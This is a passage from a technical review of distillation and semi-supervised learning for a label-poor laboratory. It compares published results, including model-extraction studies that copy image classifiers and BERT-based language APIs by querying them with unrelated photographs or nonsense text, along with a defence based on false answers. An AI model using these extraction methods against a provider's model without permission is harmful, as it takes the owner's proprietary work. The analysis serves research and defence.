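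Unlabelled images can also help when the teacher doesn't label them. Jagielski and colleagues also trained their networks to recognize whether a picture is upright, on its side or upside down, which requires no labels. With true labels for 10% of the images, this extra task raised the 200-layer network from 83.50% to 85.10%, slightly more than the teacher's labels did. Using both gave 86.17%. The 50-layer network gained at most 0.4 points from the extra task, much less than it gained from the teacher's labels.

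### The same photographs without an outside teacher

Better methods of semi-supervised learning have closed most of that gap on small images. One of them is *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which Jagielski and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. MixMatch makes two randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each unlabelled photograph and averages the network's current predictions for them. It then sharpens the average by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, with $T = 0.5$. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for cat, dog and truck become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The high temperature in distillation has the opposite effect, flattening the probabilities. The sharpened average becomes the target for both copies. Finally, MixMatch blends random pairs of pictures and blends their targets in the same proportions, so a picture that is 80% cat and 20% truck gets a target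 of 0.8 cat and 0.2 truck.

The method assumes that photographs of the same class form clusters, with few photographs between clusters. If a class boundary cuts through a cluster, the network's predictions are uncertain for many photographs. Sharpening penalizes that uncertainty, which pushes the boundary towards the gaps between clusters. A few labels are then enough to assign a class to each cluster.

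All the parts of the method matter when labels are scarce. Berthelot and colleagues tested this with 250 CIFAR-10 labels by removing one part at a time. The full method reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 72.2% without sharpening and 60.9% without blending. An older method, which trains the network on its own confident guesses, reached 50.0% with the same number of labels.

The next table compares the CIFAR-10 results of Jagielski and colleagues, who used labels from a teacher, with the original MixMatch results, which used true labels. All figures are accuracy in percent.

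| Labelled images | Teacher's labels alone | Teacher's labels and MixMatch | True labels and MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35 | 87.98 | 88.92 |
| 1,000 | 73.47 | 90.63 | 92.25 |
| 4,000 | 86.51 | 93.29 | 93.76 |

With 250 queries, the unlabelled images add almost 35 points. But 250 true labels do at least as well as 250 teacher labels, so none of this gain requires a teacher. The comparison is fairly direct, since both groups used the same type of network and averaged over five runs. It slightly favours the teacher, because Jagielski and colleagues' teacher had been trained on the same images it labelled, and its labels were therefore probably even closer to the true ones than its test accuracy suggests.

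The laboratory wouldn't stop at 250 queries, however, since it could have the classifier label every photograph. Berthelot and colleagues got about 95.8% from the same network with true labels for all 50,000 images, which is roughly what a nearly perfect teacher could offer. MixMatch gets 92.25% with the laboratory's 1,000 labels, so the outside teacher adds at most about 3.6 points. FixMatch, a successor from 2020, narrows the gap further, reaching 94.9% with 250 labels. It predicts a class for a lightly distorted copy of a photograph and, if the prediction is confident enough, uses that class as the label for a heavily distorted copy. The heavier distortions would probably raise the fully labelled result too, so the remaining gap may be somewhat more than a point.

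Unlabelled images can even reduce error more than labels do. Training on 73,257 labelled photographs of house numbers gave an error rate of 2.59%. MixMatch reached 2.22% with only 250 labels, because it also used 531,000 further unlabelled photographs of the same kind.

An outside teacher still has one practical advantage, because training on its stored answers is ordinary supervised learning, with fewer settings to get wrong. By contrast, Berthelot and colleagues took their training procedure from earlier work that had used 5,000 labelled examples to choose settings, five times as many as the laboratory has.

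### A teacher made from the same few labels

The laboratory can also build its own teacher. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) did this in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, using ImageNet with labels for 1% of the images, about 13 per class. They first trained a large network on all the images without labels, using SimCLRv2. This method makes two distorted copies of each picture and trains the network to give them similar representations, and to give copies of different pictures dissimilar ones. They then fine-tuned the network on the labelled 1%. Finally, they trained a smaller network to match the large network's outputs on all the images.

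One of their experiments separates the value of richer targets from that of more inputs. The student is a ResNet-50, and the figures are the percentage of test images for which its top choice is right.

| What the student trains on | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 12.3 | 52.0 |
| True labels and teacher's probabilities, labelled images only | 23.6 | 66.2 |
| The same, plus the unlabelled images | 69.0 | 75.1 |
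| Teacher's probabilities alone, all images | 68.9 | 74.3 |
| *The teacher itself* | *70.6* | *77.0* |

With 1% of the labels, training on the teacher's probabilities for the labelled images adds 11 points, and having the teacher label the unlabelled images adds another 45. With 10% of the labels, the gains are 14 points from the probabilities and 9 from the extra images. The extra images therefore matter most when the labelled set is tiny, as the laboratory's is.

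The 11-point gain probably overstates the benefit of soft labels, because Chen and colleagues used no strong distortions or extra regularization in this experiment. They quote another group's accuracy of 25.4% for a ResNet-50 trained on 1% of the labels, which is higher than their own student reached with the teacher's probabilities on the same images. No comparable result casts doubt on the 45-point gain from the unlabelled images.

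Once the teacher had labelled everything, the true labels added only 0.1 points with 1% of the labels and 0.8 points with 10%, since the teacher had already learned from them.

Chen and colleagues got their best results by distilling a teacher with 795 million parameters into a ResNet-50 with 24 million. The ResNet-50 reached 73.9% with 1% of the labels and 77.5% with 10%, compared with 76.6% for ordinary training on all the labels. Without distillation, a ResNet-50 pre-trained with SimCLRv2 and fine-tuned on 1% of the labels reached only 57.9%, while the large network trained the same way reached 74.9%. With all the labels, the difference between the two was 7 points instead of 17. Large networks make much better use of a few labels, and distillation on the unlabelled pool transfers most of that benefit to a network small enough to use.

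The laboratory should therefore compare an outside teacher with the best large model it could adapt itself. The outside teacher is worth having only if it labels the pool more accurately. Making its own teacher would take the laboratory a lot of computation, though. Chen and colleagues pre-trained on 128 of Google's specialized processors, going through the images 800 times.

### Many views of the same photographs

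A laboratory without a large pool of photographs can make new inputs from the ones it has, usually by cropping them. But a crop may no longer match the photograph's label. If a crop of a dog photograph contains only grass, "dog" is a bad target. A teacher run on the same crop can produce a sensible target.

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, tested how much this matters. In one version, the teacher labelled each picture once, and the student trained on random crops of it with that stored label. In another, the teacher and student always received the same crop. A third also blended pairs of pictures before giving them to both. The student was a ResNet-50, and the teacher was a much larger network with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet.

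Training on the teacher's stored answers worked no better than training on true labels. Accuracy peaked at 78.11% with stored answers and 78.15% with true labels, then fell with longer training. When the teacher and student saw the same crops, accuracy reached 81.76% after 9,600 passes through the data and was still rising. Blending images as well raised it to 82.31%.

This may explain why Jagielski and colleagues gained so little from the teacher's labels on identical images. Someone who copies a model through a paid service will normally query it once per image and store the answer. Distilling from answers stored this way gave no benefit on ImageNet, though they are still useful for images that have no label.

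On smaller datasets, Beyer and colleagues trained students that nearly matched or slightly beat their teachers. In this table, the teacher and the pre-trained ResNet-50 were both trained on ImageNet-21k first, while the distilled student started from random weights. Accuracy is in percent.

| Dataset | Training images | Labels, random weights | Distilled | Labels, pre-trained weights | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
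| Flowers | 1,020 | 66.4 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Pets | 3,312 | 74.2 | 91.1 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
| Food | 68,000 | 74.6 | 87.2 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Scenes | 76,000 | 60.6 | 74.3 | 71.6 | 74.2 |

The flowers result is far above the 41.4% that Lanzillotta and colleagues' distilled student reached with the same number of flower photographs. A thousand photographs can therefore be enough to transfer nearly all of a pre-trained teacher's ability on a task, provided that the teacher is queried on them enough times.

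The student went through the 1,020 flower photographs a million times, with new crops and blends each time, so the teacher had to label about a billion inputs. At a tenth of a cent per label, that would cost about a million dollars. Ten thousand passes gave 92.8% and would cost about $10,000. A thousand passes gave 77.5%. The method suits a laboratory that can run the teacher on its own machines. Even after a million passes, the student did slightly worse on the flowers than the pre-trained ResNet-50, which had a hundredth as many passes and no teacher. On the other three datasets, the distilled student was ahead by about 2 to 3 points.

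Longer distillation doesn't seem to help language models in the same way. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that long distillation from a well-chosen teacher only matches ordinary training on the same amount of text, and that distillation from other teachers does worse. This is probably because a language model learns to predict the next word, so the text already contains the labels. A teacher adds much more when the inputs have no trustworthy labels, as with an unlabelled photograph or an unusual crop of an image.

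### Public pre-trained models as labellers and as rivals

Since these experiments, strong public models have become an obvious source of labels. CLIP, for instance, learned from pictures and their captions, and can classify a photograph without labelled examples by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

In *Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to label ImageNet for a small ResNet-18 that started from random weights. With 16 true labels per class and no teacher, the student reached 8.2% accuracy. Adding CLIP's probabilities for the unlabelled images raised this to 51.2%. With CLIP's probabilities and no human labels, the student reached 51.0%.

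Adding 16,000 human labels raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Kang and colleagues found that the labels and CLIP's answers often pulled the student's weights in opposite directions. Giving the student a separate output layer for each, and averaging the two at the end, raised accuracy to 54.5%. Adapting CLIP to the same labels before it taught the student raised it to 57.7%. A laboratory with few labels should therefore use them to improve the teacher as well as to train the student.

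The teacher's accuracy on the pool limits how much this labelling can help. The version of CLIP in these tests classified 60.3% of ImageNet correctly, or 65.4% after adaptation. A ResNet-50 that had already learned from unlabelled images reached 66.8% with CLIP's help. Chen and colleagues got 73.9% from a ResNet-50 with slightly fewer labels and no outside teacher, although they trained for much longer.

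Another option is to adapt CLIP using only the labelled photographs. *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with methods such as FixMatch, which also train on unlabelled photographs. On ImageNet, CLIP reached 74.0% accuracy with 2% of the labels, while FixMatch reached 71.5% with 10%. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, FixMatch was more accurate, at 94.9% against 90.1% for CLIP.

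Image size explains much of this reversal. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, while CLIP takes images 224 pixels wide. When Lv and colleagues shrank the images in another dataset from 96 pixels to 32, unadapted CLIP's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 83.4%. The semi-supervised results on CIFAR-10 therefore probably overstate what the laboratory would gain from the same methods on full-sized photographs, where a pre-trained model is much more accurate. The CLIP model is also far larger than the networks trained with FixMatch.

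Pre-trained models can still gain from unlabelled pictures, but they need more accurate labels than their own predictions usually provide. Zhang and colleagues averaged results over 12 tasks that are hard for such models, including medical images and counting objects. CLIP adapted on the labelled pictures alone scored 55.7%. FixMatch lowered this to 53.7%, and training on the adapted model's own labels gave 54.7%. When they adapted CLIP and DINOv2 in two ways each and labelled every unlabelled picture by a vote of the four models, CLIP's score rose to 60.5% and DINOv2's rose from 56.0% to 61.2%. Training a model on its own labels tends to reinforce its mistakes, which other models can correct if they make different ones. This suggests that an outside classifier could be useful as one more voter even if it is no better than the laboratory's own model.

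Work from August 2026 still treats wrong self-made labels as the main obstacle. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, point out that many medium-confidence labels are correct, so discarding them wastes information, but training on them as if they were certain does harm. They send high-, medium- and low-confidence labels to separate add-on modules so that the worst labels can't distort what the model learns from the best. *Semi-Supervised Adaptation of Vision-Language Models for Image Classification* (2026) describes a method that adapts CLIP to a few labelled remote-sensing images, then adds labels it finds in the unlabelled pool. It reached 99.1% and 95.1% on two collections, 3 and 6 points above the best standard semi-supervised methods. CLIP's pre-training may account for much of that lead.

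Most of these adapted models are too large for the laboratory's purpose, so it would still have to distil one of them into a small network. To choose which model should label the photographs, it can hold back 200 of its 1,000 labelled ones and test both the outside classifier and its own adapted model on them. At around 90% accuracy, each score would vary by about 2 points by chance, so a small difference would not justify paying for 50,000 queries.

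## Teacher answers on out-of-domain inputs

The laboratory may not have 50,000 unlabelled photographs of the right kind, but pictures of other things are free and nearly unlimited, and a ten-class teacher returns ten probabilities for any picture. It might give a photograph of a house number a probability of 0.5 for "truck" and 0.3 for "ship", and divide the rest among the other classes. None of these classes is correct, but training a student on the probabilities may still make it better at recognizing real trucks and ships.

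### How an irrelevant answer can help

Shafran and colleagues explain the idea with a classifier that divides a plane into two classes along a line. Each input is a point with coordinates $x$ and $y$, and the task concerns only points with $x$ between 20 and 80. There the boundary is $y = \alpha x$, with $\alpha = 1$, and the student has to find $\alpha$. They compare three teachers that behave identically on the task and differ only outside it:

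| Teacher's boundary outside the task region | Numbers to find | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same line continues | 1 | 2 |
| A different line on each side | 5 | 6 |
| Two different lines on each side | 9 | 10 |

With the first teacher, a student that learns the slope from points near $x = 5$ or $x = 95$ also has the right slope at $x = 50$. With the other two, each outside line adds two numbers, its own slope and height, that give no information about $\alpha$. A student that doesn't know where the task region begins and ends has to learn the whole boundary. If all its inputs are between 20 and 80, two points are enough with any of the teachers. These counts are minimums because they assume each point gives the boundary's exact position, while a hard label shows only which side of the boundary the point is on.

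Out-of-domain inputs therefore help to the extent that the teacher's behaviour outside the task depends on the same parameters as its behaviour inside it. A real network is somewhere between the first teacher and the third. It uses the same weights for every picture, so the weights that detect fur on a cat or wheels on a truck also respond to fur and wheels in other pictures. *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data* (Menghani and Ravi, 2019) gives the example of a dog-breed classifier that receives pictures of every animal except dogs. An Arctic wolf looks rather like a husky, so the teacher's answer for the wolf contains information about huskies. Other animals share only a coat texture or a size with some breed, and many resemble no breed at all.

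### Students trained on unrelated photographs

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019, *Knockoff Nets*) built four teachers, for general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and the severity of eye disease in retina scans. For each teacher, they drew 60,000 random photographs from ImageNet or OpenImages, another large public collection, and trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for them. For comparison, they trained other students on each teacher's probabilities for its own training images. All the teachers and students were ResNet-34 networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

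| Task | Classes | Teacher | Student, teacher's own images | Student, ImageNet | Student, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 75.4 | 73.6 |
| Birds | 200 | 76.5 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 65.6 |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| Retina scans | 5 | 58.1 | 54.3 | 47.7 | 47.0 |

The students trained on other people's photographs kept between 81% and 96% of their teacher's accuracy. Some recognized things absent from their training photographs, such as the cartoon character Homer Simpson.

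Some of these photographs are related to the teacher's classes. By Orekondy and colleagues' count, 42% of the object classes also occur in ImageNet. Only 1% of the bird species do, but ImageNet has many other birds. It contains hummingbirds, for example, which the count leaves out because the teacher distinguishes three species of them. The retina scans are the cleanest test, since neither collection has anything like them. Random guessing would score 20% on them, and the student trained on ordinary photographs with the teacher's answers scored about 28 points higher.

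Pre-training must account for much of the students' accuracy. They started from the same pre-trained network as the teacher, which could already tell objects apart, so they mostly had to learn how the teacher had adapted it. The fair comparison is therefore with a pre-trained network trained on true labels, which in this experiment is the teacher itself. On birds, the teacher reached 76.5% accuracy with 6,000 true labels, while the student reached 68.0% with 60,000 teacher answers on ImageNet photographs.

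Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing the photographs as they went along, favouring kinds of picture for which the teacher gave confident and varied answers that the student did not yet match. Compared with random choice, this changed accuracy by between −3.1 points, on retina scans, and +4.5 points, on birds with OpenImages. On the retina scans, the teacher was confident about nearly every picture and so gave no useful signal.

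Menghani and Ravi's students probably started from random weights, since Menghani and Ravi mention pre-training only as an optional addition to their method. They gave the student no image from the task and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for another collection:

| Task | Pictures the student saw | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 99.5 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 84.7 | 79.5 |
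| Caltech-256 objects | OpenImages | 68.2 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet | OpenImages | 72.0 | 59.5 |

A student can learn to read digits at 96% accuracy from a teacher's answers on pictures of shirts and shoes. When Menghani and Ravi plotted how the teacher, a digit classifier, represents digits and clothes, some types of garment lay close to particular digits, so the teacher gave those digits higher probabilities for them.

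The digit result depends heavily on the design of the two networks. When the teacher and student were both convolutional, meaning that they look for the same small patterns all over an image, the student's accuracy was 96.2%. A simpler student without convolutions got only 68.6% from the same teacher, but 84% from a less accurate teacher of its own design. Two designs can agree on digits and still extend their answers to clothing in different ways, as the three linear teachers do outside the task region. The mismatch did little harm when the simpler student also trained on real digits with the convolutional teacher's answers, reaching 98.2%.

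A few real images also helped with the objects. Menghani and Ravi took the student with 64.0%, continued training it on the teacher's answers for 10 Caltech images per class, and got 71.6%. With 20 per class they got 74.5%, and with all the images 76.5%, over eight points better than the teacher. This is a promising approach for a laboratory with few real photographs, because the out-of-domain stage needs no labels and the real photographs can come last. But they don't report a result for training on 10 images per class alone, so it isn't clear how much the OpenImages stage contributed to the 71.6%.

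### Nonsense text

With text, the inputs need not make sense. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied language classifiers built on BERT, a network that had learned general features of English from a large body of unlabelled text. The students also started from the pre-trained BERT. The researchers trained one set of students on the teacher's answers to random sequences of words, and another on its answers to sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia.

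For some tasks, the inputs needed a little structure. In one task, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two unrelated strings of words would nearly always get the same answer, so Krishna and colleagues made the second string by replacing three words of the first. For questions about a passage, they drew random words from the passage and put a word such as "what" in front. The questions were gibberish even when the passages came from Wikipedia.

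In the main comparison, the number of queries equalled the number of examples in the teacher's training set. The next table compares the copies with BERT models trained on true labels. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for passage questions, which are scored by F1, a measure of how much an answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Task | All true labels (teacher) | 10% of true labels | Copy, nonsense | Copy, Wikipedia |
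|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence | 93.1 | 90.4 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Implication between sentences | 85.8 | 81.9 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Questions about a passage | 90.6 | 84.1 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 76.1 | 63.3 | failed | 66.8 |

The copies are impressive compared with a student that knows nothing about the task, but less so compared with the same pre-trained network trained on a tenth of the true labels (second column). That network beats copies trained on a full set of nonsense queries by 0.3 to 5.6 points on all three tasks where nonsense worked at all. Copies trained on Wikipedia text beat it on three of the four tasks. More queries sometimes help. Using ten times as many nonsense questions about passages raised the F1 score from 79.1 to 85.8, just above the score with a tenth of the true labels. On the yes-or-no questions, always giving the more common answer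 would be right 62.1% of the time, so neither the network trained on a tenth of the labels nor the copy had learned very much.

Krishna and colleagues then repeated the passage task with QANet, a small network with no pre-trained language model. Trained on the real passages and questions, it scored 79.6 with the true answers and 79.5 with the teacher's. Trained on the teacher's answers to other inputs, it scored 55.9 with nonsense and 58.9 with Wikipedia text. These students still used pre-trained vectors that represent the meaning of single words. Without the vectors, QANet scored 70.3 when trained on real inputs and 43.2 when trained on nonsense. Moving from real inputs to Wikipedia lowered BERT's score by 4.5 points and that of QANet with word vectors by over 20. A student that already represents language well can apparently make up for much of what strange inputs lack.

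Krishna and colleagues trained five teachers on the same data with different random seeds to find out what the students could be learning from gibberish. The teachers' average agreement, measured by F1, was 90.4 on real test questions, 53.0 on the Wikipedia questions and 41.2 on nonsense. More than half of the content of a teacher's answers to nonsense is thus an accident of its own training, which an equally good teacher would not reproduce. Students trained on questions where the five teachers agreed did much better than students trained on the same number of random questions, especially when that number was small. This fits the linear example. The answers that teachers share are the ones most likely to come from the task, and the rest are like the extra lines outside the task region.

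The teachers' shared answers don't correspond to anything people would recognize. Three people answered nonsense questions on which all five teachers agreed. They gave the teachers' exact answer only 22% of the time, compared with 77% for the right answers to real questions.

Copying worked poorly when the teacher could mark questions as unanswerable. Krishna and colleagues trained another teacher on a dataset in which a third of the questions have no answer in the passage. It marked 97.2% of the nonsense questions as unanswerable. The student learned to do the same, and it scored 26.6 on real, answerable questions, compared with the teacher's 82.1. A teacher that reliably recognizes irrelevant inputs gives the same answer to all of them, so a student can learn almost nothing from those answers.

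### A teacher with different origins

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the Knockoff Nets experiment with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. They confirmed its results for objects and birds, and found that the method also worked on traffic signs (94.8% for the student, 98.1% for the teacher) and CIFAR-10 (88.2% for the student, 94.6% for the teacher). On retina scans, the student reached only 53.5%, compared with 71.1% for the teacher.

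They then replaced two of the teachers with small networks trained from scratch, and kept the students pre-trained:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pre-trained | 98.1 | 94.8 |
| Traffic signs, from scratch | 91.5 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 94.6 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 84.5 | 61.4 |

The traffic-sign teacher lost 6.6 points of accuracy, and its student lost 40. Atli and colleagues conclude that the method works much better when the teacher's performance comes from a pre-trained model. This is probably because two networks with the same ImageNet training respond similarly to unfamiliar pictures, so the student only has to learn the remaining difference. The new teachers also had fewer layers and were trained with different settings, so shared pre-training may not be the only cause. A difference in design alone mattered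 less, since pre-trained VGG16 students still reached 90.1% on traffic signs when they learned from the pre-trained teacher, which had a different design.

The choice of transfer images also affects the student's accuracy. When Atli and colleagues used retina scans as the transfer set for the other four teachers, the students' accuracy fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%. The scans all look alike, so they test very little of what a classifier for birds or traffic signs can do. Even a varied set covers some classes poorly. The CIFAR-10 teacher rarely labeled an ImageNet photograph "deer" or "horse", and the student did worst on those classes, trailing the teacher by 17 points on horses but only 2 on automobiles.

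If the laboratory's classifier is a network of unknown origin, these results give reason to doubt that the laboratory would get the results Orekondy and colleagues did. It can easily check by testing the student on its held-back labelled photographs.

### What real inputs contribute

Atli and colleagues also argued that anyone who wants to copy a classifier can usually find pictures of the right kind. Shafran and colleagues measured how much such pictures matter. They gave the student a random part of the teacher's own training images and filled the rest of a fixed number of queries with something else. For CIFAR-10 the total was 50,000, the size of the training set. The fillers were images of random noise, photographs of house numbers and the pictures in CIFAR-100, plus a separate test with 20 million synthetic queries. They describe no pre-training for the CIFAR-10 students. These are some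 of their results with the teacher's probabilities as targets:

| Real images | Other images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 49,500 of random noise | 47.2 |
| 500 (1%) | 49,500 of house numbers | 75.3 |
| 5,000 (10%) | none | 79.2 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 45,000 of random noise | 82.6 |
| 25,000 (50%) | none | 92.1 |
| *The teacher itself* | | *95.5* |

Out-of-domain queries improved accuracy "by up to 50%" with 1% of the real images, and by at most 1.4% with half of the real images. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. They are probably points, because an appendix describes a rise from 26.43% to 47.24% as an improvement of 20.8%, whereas the relative gain would be 79%. The distinction hardly matters for the 1.4%, since a student at 92.1% would end up at about 93.5% either way.

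With 500 real photographs and the teacher's answers on images of house numbers, the student comes within four points of one with 5,000 real photographs. The laboratory, with 1,000, is in the range where such out-of-domain images could help. But better training can achieve something similar without them. Jagielski and colleagues' networks reached 73.5% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images and no others, so some of the gain from house numbers may only make up for weak training.

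Real inputs remain the main influence on accuracy throughout. Going from 5,000 to 25,000 of them adds 13 points, while 45,000 noise images add about three. On the sentence-pair task that Krishna and colleagues used, training on only 10% of the real inputs gave 77.9% accuracy, against 83.6% for the teacher. For a fixed number of real inputs, adding more irrelevant ones soon stopped helping in most cases.

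Work on copying still tends to assume access to real inputs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two standard procedures, but draws the queries from a fifth of the dataset that also supplied the teacher's training examples. The resulting accuracy figures are little evidence of how well copying works with unrelated inputs.

### Making the irrelevant answers uninformative

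Shafran and colleagues suspected that the gains existed only because the teacher's answers on irrelevant inputs happened to reveal its behaviour on relevant ones. To test this, they built a modified teacher that handles each query in three steps:

1. It computes the original teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 2.
2. If the highest probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, it returns the original answer.
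3. Otherwise it returns a false answer that looks like a real one.

The false answers had to be consistent, because a student could average out pure noise. Each class had five reference points, and each query got the answer assigned to the nearest one. The researchers shuffled the classes first, so a query near a reference point for "cat" might get probabilities like those the teacher normally gives to ships. In the linear example, this corresponds to adding new lines outside the task region while leaving the task itself mostly unchanged.

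The CIFAR-10 students then lost most of the accuracy they had gained from the additional queries, and in some cases did worse than students trained on only the real images. They agreed with the false pattern more often than the 10% expected by chance, so they had learned some of it, but this did not help them with the task. Pre-trained students classifying objects, birds and indoor scenes also lost accuracy, and those with many real images did worse than if they had made no extra queries.

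The effect was weaker in the language task. A random string of real words shares its vocabulary with real sentences, so the teacher was often just as confident about it and returned its true answer. Random strings of letters, which contain few real words, behaved more like random images.

The modification also made the teacher less accurate. At a threshold of 0.9, the teacher gave false answers to 15.9% of real test images, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. At 0.95, its accuracy fell to 60.4%. False answers to the students' real inputs could therefore explain some of the students' losses, but probably not many, because the teacher had trained on those images and was presumably confident about them.

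Shafran and colleagues conclude from the result that copying with few queries and few real inputs works only if the teacher's out-of-domain answers are informative. That seems right, but the modified teacher is artificial. The unmodified teachers' answers were informative enough to add tens of points when real images were scarce. Whether another teacher's answers are informative depends on how it was built, as both the teachers trained from scratch and the one that marks questions as unanswerable show. A teacher's confidence doesn't indicate whether its answers are informative. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the unmodified CIFAR-10 teacher assigned a probability above 90% to a single class for 59% of random-noise images.

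### Why soft labels sometimes add nothing

On real images, Shafran and colleagues' student models learned at about the same speed and did almost equally well with probabilities, hard labels and true labels. Yet Lanzillotta and colleagues found that probabilities improved results by up to 25 points on identical images.

Part of the conflict disappears when one separates the kinds of input. Shafran and colleagues themselves found a large benefit on irrelevant images. With 1% real images and the rest noise, probabilities gave 47.2% and hard labels 26.4%. With house numbers the figures were 75.3% and 68.1%, and with 10% real images and the rest noise the gap shrank to about one point. Atli and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer on out-of-domain images for five teachers:

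| Task | Classes | Probabilities | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 68.5 | 41.9 |
| Birds | 200 | 54.8 | 18.0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1 | 53.6 |
| Retina scans | 5 | 59.3 | 54.7 |

A teacher's probabilities are more useful than its hard labels here because an irrelevant picture has no true label. Calling a house number a truck is simply wrong, but the probabilities at least show how strongly its edges and colours point towards each class. Most of the benefit comes from the few highest probabilities. For the object classifier, Orekondy and colleagues found that students trained on hard labels reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy of students trained on full probabilities. Students trained on the top two probabilities reached 91%, and those trained on the top five reached 96%. Rounding all the probabilities to two decimals lowered accuracy by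 only 1%.

Three differences between the experiments might explain why they disagree on real images. First, Shafran and colleagues queried the teacher with its own training images. A network usually gives very confident predictions on the examples it trained on. If its logits for a training photograph of a cat are 12 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are 0.9997, 0.0003 and almost zero. For training purposes, that is a hard label, and it is nearly always correct, so all three kinds of target become the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lanzillotta and colleagues' teacher for CIFAR-100 had trained on the full set of 50,000 images, so their students' images must have come from that set too.

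The second possible explanation is temperature. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities in the same example become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the student can again learn that the cat looks more like a dog than a truck. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that higher temperatures helped, particularly with little data. Shafran and colleagues mention no temperature for training their students, so they presumably used 1. Orekondy and colleagues did use 1. On the teachers' own images, their students scored 3.8 points higher than the teachers, which had trained on the true labels, for objects, but 6.2 lower for birds, 0.5 lower for indoor scenes and 3.8 lower for retina scans. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because only the teachers trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images.

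A temperature of 1 would do less harm out of domain if the teacher's predictions are less confident on unfamiliar pictures. That could explain why probabilities helped so much in Atli and colleagues' experiment and so little in Shafran and colleagues'. Repeating Shafran and colleagues' comparison at a temperature of 4, and separately on real images that the teacher was not trained on, could test this hypothesis.

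The third possible explanation is the number of classes, since a soft label with more classes contains more numbers. Atli and colleagues explain their own results this way, and hard labels do lower scores most on the two tasks with at least 200 classes. Krishna and colleagues found that hard labels lowered scores by less than one point on tasks with two or three classes. But in the table above, hard labels lower the score by only 0.8 points on traffic signs, which have 43 classes, and by 17.5 on CIFAR-10, which has ten. On real images, Shafran and colleagues saw no advantage for probabilities even with 67, 200 and 256 classes, though their students were pre-trained and may have had less to learn from the extra numbers. More classes may well increase the benefit of soft labels when the probabilities are spread out, but they don't seem to create a benefit otherwise.

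The laboratory's photographs are new to the classifier, so its answers on them should be less extreme than on its own training images. If the classifier returns probabilities with enough decimals, the laboratory can try several temperatures on the stored answers without querying the classifier again.

### Ultrasound images

Shafran and colleagues doubt that copying saves money in general, but they make an exception for medical data, where labels are expensive. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier for detecting gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. It was trained on a dataset of 1,255 labelled images from 218 patients and had an accuracy of 90.2%.

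Hard labels from the teacher were available for 5,000 images from a different public collection of 64 ultrasound videos. These images are much closer to the task than ordinary photographs, but they come from other patients, and neighbouring frames of a video look almost the same. Four student designs started from ImageNet weights and trained only on the teacher's answers to randomly chosen frames. They reached between 62.3% and 71.3%.

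Raj and colleagues then added the video frames that they had not sent to the teacher. They first trained a model on the 5,000 answers. This model and a running average of the student's weights then supplied soft labels for the remaining frames, but only where the first model was more than 95% confident. This raised accuracy for all four designs, by 0.8 to 5.7 points, and the best student reached 77.0%. Unlabelled images are harder to use when they differ from the test images, and FixMatch, which did so well on small photographs, did slightly worse here than using the teacher's answers alone (65.6% against 66.4%).

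Raj and colleagues emphasize that their best student was more accurate than the two radiologists in an earlier study, who scored 70.0% and 68.3%. The student found 90% of the cancers, compared with 71% and 73% for the radiologists. But it also raised more false alarms, clearing 76% of the patients' images without cancer, compared with 87% and 81% for the radiologists. The reported percentages fit a test set of only 122 images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.8 points, and a student's accuracy could easily be off by four points in either direction. Several of the differences between methods come from only a few images.

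Raj and colleagues don't report how accurate the same pre-trained students would be with a few hundred expert labels, which a hospital would want to know before relying on a teacher. The students might do better with those labels than with the teacher's answers, since the teacher had at most 1,255 expert labels for images of the right kind and is 13 points more accurate than the best student, which had 5,000 answers on images from elsewhere. The teacher's design is also specialized for the task, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. A hospital that can have specialists label even 200 of its own scans could train the same student with and without the teacher's answers and compare the two on held-out scans.

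## Distilling with generated inputs or a single image

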